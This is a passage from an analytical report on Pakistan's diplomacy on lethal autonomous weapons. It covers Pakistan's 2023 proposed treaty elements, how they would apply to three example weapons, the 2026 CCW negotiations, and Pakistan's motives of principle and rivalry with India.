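In the same paper Pakistan stated that Protocols I and IV had banned the "production and use" of certain weapons, but neither protocol prohibits production. Protocol I is a single sentence prohibiting the use of any weapon whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Pakistan used the claim about production to support its case for a protocol that would cover development as well as use, so the mistake makes that request look more routine than it was.

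The CCW's parties can still agree to go further than they did in 1995. Their amended protocol on mines already regulates production by requiring anti-personnel mines made after 1 January 1997 to be detectable with ordinary mine detectors. But the treaties that ban the development and production of anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, adopted in 1997 and 2008, were negotiated outside the CCW.

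### The six prohibitions of 2023

Pakistan proposed to forbid the development, deployment and use, "in all circumstances", of an autonomous weapon that:

- makes its own choices about force, without "human control over the decision to use force";
- cannot tell civilians, combatants and people *hors de combat* (out of the fight through injury, capture or surrender) apart, or attacks civilian objects indiscriminately;
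- causes unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury;
- cannot take the precautions needed to spare civilians during an attack;
- causes incidental civilian harm greater than the military advantage expected;
- has effects that people cannot adequately predict, understand and explain.

The middle four restate existing IHL, but they turn rules about attacks into rules about weapons, which does not always work. Proportionality is the clearest case, because the same missile can be lawful against a tank in a desert and unlawful against the same tank beside a school. Pakistan presumably meant to ban weapons that no one could use proportionately, but its wording would permanently ban a weapon that "causes" excessive harm, without specifying whether one bad strike would be enough.

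The first and last items add more to the law than the others. The scope of the last item depends heavily on the word "adequately". Engineers can test an image-recognition system thousands of times and know its error rate without being able to explain why it classified a particular truck as a tank. A strict reader could read the last item as prohibiting most weapons that rely on machine learning, while a lenient one might accept good test results.

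The list omits production and transfer. Leaving out transfer is surprising because Protocol IV forbids the transfer of blinding laser weapons, and Pakistan warned elsewhere in the paper that armed groups might obtain autonomous weapons.

### Conditions, accountability and national reviews

A weapon under human control would still have to meet seven conditions. It must be unable to change its situation of use or its targeting parameters without a person's explicit approval. It may target only objects that are "military objectives by nature". Its designers must limit the scope and scale of its use, including the time and area in which it operates, and must make it transparent, reliable and predictable in how it identifies and selects potential targets. It may operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and a person must be able to interrupt it at every stage.

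Some of Pakistan's proposed terms are very strict. Under IHL, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A warship is one by nature, while a farmhouse becomes one only when fighters use it. Pakistan's wording covers only objects that are military objectives by nature, so it would allow attacks on the warship but not on the farmhouse. Because it refers only to objects, read literally it would also bar a permitted weapon from ever targeting a person, although an attack on a tank kills the crew.

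Several of the conditions closely resemble recommendations that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in May 2021. The ICRC also recommended an explicit ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but Pakistan did not include one. In a later submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC wrote that the need for control should guide a treaty "even if 'human control' is not explicitly included as a requirement". Pakistan, by contrast, explicitly used human control to separate the weapons it would prohibit from those it would regulate.

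Pakistan proposed that the people responsible for and in control of a weapon remain accountable for the consequences of its use, in line with the rules on state responsibility. Those rules determine when a state owes reparation, not which officer should stand trial. Pakistan also wanted states to create oversight and redress mechanisms for both suspected and documented violations. It did not specify whether these would be national or international.

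Pakistan considered national weapons reviews useful but insufficient, because other states cannot verify them and governments would apply different standards. It also argued that compliance with international humanitarian law could not be left "to the sole prerogative of national authorities". It accepted voluntary transparency and confidence-building measures only as a complement to binding rules.

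These are reasonable objections, but Pakistan's own proposal does not fully meet them. Pakistan described compliance and verification provisions as "key ingredients" of binding rules, but its proposed elements included no inspections, declarations or complaints procedure. Verification would be difficult in any case. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones may differ only in a software setting that determines whether a person must approve an attack. Pakistan suggested that a technical annex might be necessary, and this could address some of these problems.

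### Three weapons as an illustration

Pakistan's paper did not apply its tests to particular weapons. The examples below are this report's own, and the results depend on what "human control over the decision to use force" means. It could mean that a person must decide on each attack, or that a person sets the limits and switches the weapon on, after which the machine may attack anything within those limits.

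| Weapon | A person must decide on each attack | Setting limits and activating the weapon is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Ship's missile defence in automatic mode | Prohibited | Permitted where no civilians are present |
| Loitering munition that chooses its own target | Prohibited | Permitted against some military equipment, if it meets the other conditions |

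Pakistan addressed its conditions to "weapons with 'human control over the decision to use force'", and did not repeat the word "autonomous". Read literally, that includes an ordinary drone, since a pilot picks the target and fires. The conditions would then bar the drone from attacking a house that fighters were using, or any target near civilians. But an ordinary drone falls outside both Pakistan's description of LAWS and the provisional description in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, which covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Pakistan probably meant autonomous weapons under human control, and a treaty would have to state this.

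A drone with software that proposes targets is harder to classify. The pilot formally makes every decision, but may have only a few seconds to approve a recommendation and no independent way to check it. Pakistan's paper sets no minimum for the time or information a person needs to be in control.

The crew chooses the sector and the kind of threat, and the ship's defences then detect and shoot down incoming missiles. If Pakistan's first prohibition means that a person must approve each shot, the system would often be useless, and weapons such as the American Aegis would be illegal in automatic mode. If a person only has to activate the system, it meets most of the conditions, because a missile is a military objective by nature, the area is limited, and the crew can switch the system off. The ban on operating near civilians would still be a problem in a port or under a busy air route.

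A loitering munition flies over an area, searches for a target and crashes into it. On the more permissive reading, such a munition might meet every condition if it searched only for air-defence radars, for half an hour, over empty desert, and an operator could call it off. One that searched for armed men in a town would not, because it would target people and operate among civilians. If it could also add new kinds of target to its list in flight, it would break the rule on changing parameters.

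So the control test alone does not distinguish the ship's gun from the radar-hunting munition. Both pass if setting limits in advance counts as control, and both are illegal if a human must decide on every attack. Any distinction between them would have to rest mainly on the conditions on targets and civilians.

Pakistan's text gives some support to both readings, but the permissive one is slightly more likely. Pakistan wrote that any weapon that selects and engages targets outside human control violates IHL, which favours the stricter reading. But the limits on time and area, and the requirement that a person can interrupt the weapon, make most sense for a machine that acts by itself for a while. Pakistan also required "explicit approval by a human" for changes to the targeting parameters, and it could have used the same words in the first prohibition if it wanted a person to approve each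 attack, but it did not.

### A retreat, a clarification or an adjustment

In 2016 Pakistan called LAWS unethical "by nature" and wanted nobody to develop them further. In 2023 it defined LAWS as weapons with autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, and would have let states develop some of them, which looks like a retreat. Pakistan also stopped asking for the moratorium. It did not mention one in its First Committee statements of 2021, 2023 or 2025, although it warned of a new arms race in its statement of 24 October 2023.

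It is also possible that Pakistan never meant to ban missile defences but did not say so clearly until 2023. In 2017 it condemned any weapon that "delegates life and death decisions to machines", and such a weapon would still fail the first test of the 2023 paper. If Pakistan had earlier used "LAWS" only for weapons outside human control, it needed a second category once it began using the term more broadly. Human Rights Watch still listed Pakistan as a supporter of a ban in 2020, after the wording had changed. But it defined a ban as a prohibition on weapons that lack meaningful human control, so its list cannot show whether Pakistan had once wanted a broader ban.

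The timing suggests that Pakistan was adjusting to the negotiations. It adopted a phrase that the Non-Aligned Movement was already using, in the same year that Russia and the United States again rejected treaty talks at the CCW as "premature". A treaty that leaves room for missile defences is more likely to be adopted by a body that decides by consensus. Ahmed added the word "appropriate" in 2019, which left open how far the treaty would prohibit or regulate the weapons. In 2023 Pakistan acknowledged that states had not agreed on "the level of prohibitions and regulations".

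Pakistan most likely changed its wording to adapt to the negotiations, but in doing so it made a real concession. If the permissive reading of human control is right, Pakistan gave up its objection to machines that choose among military objects within limits set by people. It conceded much less on machines that target people, which would still fail either the control test or the rule that restricts targets to military objects.

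## Negotiations, votes and Pakistan's own weapons

Pakistan drafted its 2023 treaty terms for the CCW, where any of the 128 parties can block a new protocol. Several parties, including the United States and Russia, do not want a binding protocol. Pakistan has nevertheless kept its demand in that forum, while adding armed drones to its own forces.

### Why Pakistan stays with the CCW

In a 2026 article for CISS, a think tank in Islamabad, Muhammad Ali Baig attributed the slow progress on LAWS largely to this consensus rule. The rule affects procedure as well as substance. Russia has objected for years to the way non-governmental organisations take part in CCW meetings, and the parties have not settled the dispute. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and delegations skipped the general debate.

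Governments that lose patience with consensus can negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Pakistan has joined neither treaty. It says it does not support arms treaties concluded outside the UN framework, and has given this as a reason for rejecting the cluster munitions convention. It also had a military reason to stay out, because it makes and stockpiles cluster munitions.

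A forum's UN status does not fully explain Pakistan's choice of forum. The General Assembly convened the conference that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but Pakistan and the other nuclear-armed states stayed away. That conference could take decisions by vote, and Pakistan seems to want a forum where it can block them. Since 2009, in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, it has blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, arguing that the treaty would lock in India's larger stocks. That record makes its complaint about a "handful of states" obstructing talks on LAWS rather awkward.

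Pakistan says it prefers the CCW because the convention balances humanitarian concerns against the security interests of states. Arab News' *Pakistan voices concern over supply of advanced weapons* reported that a Pakistani delegate at the UN attributed the convention's success to this "delicate balance". According to Dawn, Ambassador Masood Khan used the same phrase about unexploded ordnance and mines in August 2005, long before anyone at the CCW discussed autonomous weapons. So Pakistan did not invent its preference for the CCW to slow down a ban on LAWS.

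Pakistan generally appeals to legitimacy and reach to answer the objection that a state that wants a ban should not leave the decision to the ban's opponents. Speaking of military AI in 2025, it said that initiatives outside the UN had some value but could not replace the UN's "legitimacy, inclusivity, and universality", and that exclusive arrangements might deepen global divisions. Singapore made the practical version of this argument in September 2026, saying that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to develop and operate the weapons stayed outside it.

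This answer is stronger in South Asia than elsewhere. Like Pakistan, India has stayed out of the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, but both countries have joined all five CCW protocols. If Pakistan signed a treaty made outside the CCW, it might accept limits that India did not. The CCW does not remove that risk, because each party chooses which protocols to join, and India could let a protocol on LAWS be adopted and then not ratify it. Because the CCW decides by consensus, India could also veto the terms.

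Opponents of new rules also support keeping the discussions in the CCW. Russia told the other parties in September 2026 that discussing LAWS elsewhere would be counterproductive, and India warned against "parallel mandates". But South Africa, which wants negotiations, also cautioned against moving them. Support for the CCW is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. A more serious problem is that Pakistan has no evident plan if the CCW fails. Panama and the State of Palestine pointed to Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. Adopting the protocol would probably still take consensus, but a single state could not prevent the conference from meeting.

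### The growing coalition and the 2016 presidency

Five states called for a ban in May 2014. The number had risen to nineteen by the end of the CCW's Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, and to thirty by 2020. Most were developing countries with little prospect of leading in military robotics, with China the main exception.

In November 2026 about 100 states supported binding rules. That number is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a government can support binding rules that prohibit very little. The coalition grew partly because its demand became broader and less exact, as Pakistan's wording did after 2018.

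Pakistan was most visible in the process when its ambassador in Geneva, Tehmina Janjua, presided over the Fifth Review Conference. That October, Pakistan had called the conference "an excellent opportunity" and repeated its demand for a ban and a moratorium. The conference set up the GGE, which replaced three years of informal expert meetings with a standing body open to every party. An Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the group's first sessions.

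The presidency shows that Pakistan invested in the process, but its importance is easily overstated. The last informal meeting, in April 2016, had already recommended considering such a group, and a president could help states reach consensus but not impose it. The GGE's mandate was also to discuss LAWS, not to negotiate a ban. In 2017, Pakistan modestly described the conference as useful for taking stock.

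Ambassador Khalil Hashmi chaired the CCW's annual meeting in 2019. Pakistan's foreign ministry presented his election as recognition of the country's contribution to arms control, according to the Daily Times. The parties at that meeting endorsed eleven guiding principles on LAWS, none of which required a government to give up a weapon. They agreed that humanitarian law applies in full to the weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them.

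Three years later Hashmi was blunter. He called LAWS "perhaps the defining concern" in arms control, along with weapons of mass destruction, Associated Press of Pakistan reported. He wanted a "handful of states" to stop opposing negotiations, but did not name them in the report. In September 2026 Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on such issues, listed the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the key opponents. AFP quoted the list in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

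### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly decides by majority, so states can show support there even if others object. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Pakistan voted in favour, while India and Russia voted against.

Despite its vote, Pakistan did not want the Assembly to take over from the GGE. In the First Committee that autumn, it noted the new resolution and said that the GGE should continue its work towards a CCW protocol. It added that other disarmament bodies could deal with the broader subject of military AI, provided that they did not duplicate the GGE's work. Pakistan had submitted its own paper on military AI to the Conference on Disarmament.

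In 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution supporting the GGE's draft text, according to CISS. One vote in such a large majority is little evidence of a government's motives, and General Assembly resolutions are not binding. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Pakistan's vote was consistent with its policy and required it to give up almost nothing. India's vote against is more informative because it shows that the two rivals disagreed even about a modest step.

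### The text of September 2026

In the early hours of 5 September 2026, the GGE agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as non-binding. The states left open whether any future instrument would be a treaty.

They also settled, at least provisionally, what LAWS are. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told delegates that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It covers a weapon if the operators choose a class of targets and the machine decides which members of the class to attack. Different wording applies if the operators have themselves identified a particular enemy formation. Pakistan took a similar approach in 2023, when it described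 LAWS as "a capability category", but the similarity does not prove that Pakistan influenced the outcome.

Pakistan got less of what it wanted on substance. States agreed that using the weapons lawfully requires "control and human judgment". But earlier drafts had also called for the weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable, and Brazil complained that the final text omitted all three. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets. The ICRC said that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had been dropped despite broad support. In 2023 Pakistan had wanted to prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and to require human approval for changes to targeting. As a party, it could have withheld its agreement in September but did not.

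Many other supporters of a treaty made the same compromise. Austria said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Turkey, which has sold armed drones to Pakistan, stated for the record that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Pakistan probably judged, as Brazil and Norway did, that a weak text was a better basis for negotiations than none.

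The parties met again the following week to prepare for the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), an automatic transcript of the general debate, contains no statement by Pakistan, and the United Nations transcript of the debate on LAWS contains none either. Among the other South Asian states at the meeting, Sri Lanka asked for negotiations on a binding treaty prohibiting weapons outside human control. Bangladesh also wanted negotiations and praised the consensus rule. India wanted the group to keep deliberating and to avoid stigmatising new technology.

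Pakistan, the first state to call for a ban, said nothing in two debates. The timing was odd, but the silence was not a change of policy, since Pakistan's views were well known and small disarmament teams cannot speak everywhere. The Non-Aligned Movement, to which Pakistan belongs, was entitled to nominate the president of the coming conference but could not produce a candidate, and the post went to Julien Thoeni of Switzerland.

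### The decision of 21 November 2026

The Review Conference opened on 16 November and ran into Saturday morning. By its midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters, in The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), put the final number at around 100 and reported that the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and negotiators spent much of the last night on a few words.

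They agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Thoeni said that multilateral diplomacy could still deliver results. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

Pakistan's policy places it with the majority. As recently as October 2025, it had asked for a protocol containing prohibitions and regulations. The result fell short of that standard, because a non-binding accord would leave the rules to national authorities. The same opponents can still withhold consensus in 2028. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the UN framework. If states start one, Pakistan will have to choose between pursuing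 a ban there and staying with the forum it prefers.

On 25 November Pakistan's UN ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, spoke at a Security Council debate on emerging technologies. Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reported that he asked for military restraint and confidence-building measures. He wanted humans to keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and said that AI systems must never target the networks governments use to command their nuclear forces. According to the same report, it was Secretary-General António Guterres who demanded urgent negotiations on a LAWS treaty.

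Pakistan had been blunter at the Council in September 2025, when Defence Minister Khawaja Muhammad Asif said that AI applications without "meaningful human control" should be prohibited, according to Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI*. A news report of one speech is weak evidence that Pakistan had become less supportive of a prohibition a year later. But Shah's emphasis fits the move in Pakistan's arguments since 2023 away from the morality of machine killing and towards the danger of nuclear war.

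### Armed drones and autonomous weapons

On 7 September 2015 Pakistan's military announced that its Burraq drone had killed three militants in the Shawal valley, near the Afghan border. It was the first reported use of a Pakistani armed drone, in the region where Pakistan had publicly objected to American strikes. Pakistan has since bought larger armed drones from China and Turkey and developed more of its own.

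Pakistan's armed drones are consistent with its call for a ban on LAWS, because a person flies them and decides when to fire. Pakistan has long treated the two subjects separately. When Ambassador Zamir Akram asked for norms on armed drones in October 2014, he addressed LAWS separately, according to Dawn's *Use of armed drones must comply with international law*. The Burraq strike is harder to reconcile with Mariam Aftab's complaint in 2013 about "one-sided killing", since the militants in the Shawal valley could not shoot back at the pilot. Pakistan could reply that it was acting on its own territory, but this argument about sovereignty would not address her complaint about risk.

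The conflict with India in May 2025 involved weapons that are harder to classify. During four days of fighting, Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian Harop drones, and India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones across the border in one night. These numbers are uncertain because each government was describing its enemy's attacks during the conflict.

The Harop is an Israeli loitering munition related to the Harpy, which Christof Heyns mentioned in 2013. It can home in on radar signals by itself, or an operator can choose the target through its camera. Whether a particular Harop attack was autonomous depends on how the crew used it. Asif told the Security Council that the two countries' exchange had involved "autonomous munitions". He was right that such weapons had reached South Asia, but his description does not establish that a machine chose any of the targets.

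The same caution applies to Pakistan. Indian reports said that it had used one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets and explode. If a person enters the coordinates, the drone does not select its target, even though nobody steers it on the way. It is closer to a cruise missile than to the weapons Pakistan wants to ban. The same drone would count as a lethal autonomous weapon, as in den Bosch interprets the term, if it had software that recognised vehicles near those coordinates and chose among them.

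Pakistan is also developing AI skills. Its air force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020. Armed forces use AI for maintenance, intelligence and planning as well as targeting, so the centre is not evidence that Pakistan is building autonomous weapons. There is no well-documented case of Pakistan using a weapon that chose its own targets outside human control. Outsiders would find such use difficult to detect, because wreckage may not reveal which software mode the operator had selected.

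### The warning in the 2023 paper

Pakistan ended its 2023 paper by warning that, without rules, states would have to defend themselves with what they had. In that warning it did not claim to have autonomous weapons or announce that it would build them, but it did not promise to refrain either.

The warning matches what Pakistan says about other arms. At the UN Disarmament Commission in April 2025, Pakistan asked states to address the motives for acquiring weapons, including "perceived threats" from superior conventional forces. According to APP's *Pakistan warns of consequences of military AI* (2025), Ambassador Asim Iftikhar Ahmad told the commission that autonomous weapons could start new arms races, and in the same speech called for balanced reductions in conventional forces. Pakistan presents its own arming as a response to stronger rivals, so it would probably see acquiring an autonomous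 weapon the same way.

Pakistan has combined these two policies before. After India's nuclear test in 1974, it proposed that South Asia should be free of nuclear weapons. It kept proposing this at the UN while developing its own, which it tested in May 1998, about two weeks after India tested again. The proposal may well have been sincere, since a region without nuclear weapons would have suited Pakistan as the weaker side, but Pakistan also prepared for it to fail.

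### Principle and rivalry

There is considerable evidence that Pakistan's position is partly about India. In a First Committee speech in 2021, Pakistan complained that its proposals for a conventional balance in South Asia had been deliberately stalled, said that advanced weapons were eroding stability there, and then turned to LAWS. The speech that Arab News reported also combined a complaint about advanced arms going to "one state" in the region with a request for a protocol. India has a much larger economy and defence budget, and can buy from Israel and the United States. A treaty limiting autonomous weapons would cap an advantage that Pakistan might not be able to match.

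Rivalry with India does not fully explain Pakistan's position. Pakistan first spoke at the Human Rights Council, where India was not the subject, and drew on its experience of American drones. It has called for a ban for thirteen years, under several governments. The rules it proposed would also bind its own forces, and some are stricter than it would need if its only aim were to slow India down.

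There is limited evidence that Pakistan's position rests on principle, because the position has required little sacrifice so far. Giving up a weapon it has not fielded is easy, and the need for consensus has kept it from having to ratify anything. A better test would be whether Pakistan would accept a ban that India refused. Its record on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear material suggests that it would not, as does the warning in its 2023 paper.

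Pakistan has probably acted from both principle and rivalry with India, and for most of the period both motives have led to the same policy. Principle better explains the moral objection of 2013 and 2014, while rivalry better explains the later concern with escalation, the attachment to a forum that includes India, and the refusal to promise restraint unilaterally. Self-interest does not make Pakistan's arguments wrong, since a country that expects to face these weapons across a disputed border has good reason to think about how they might start a war.
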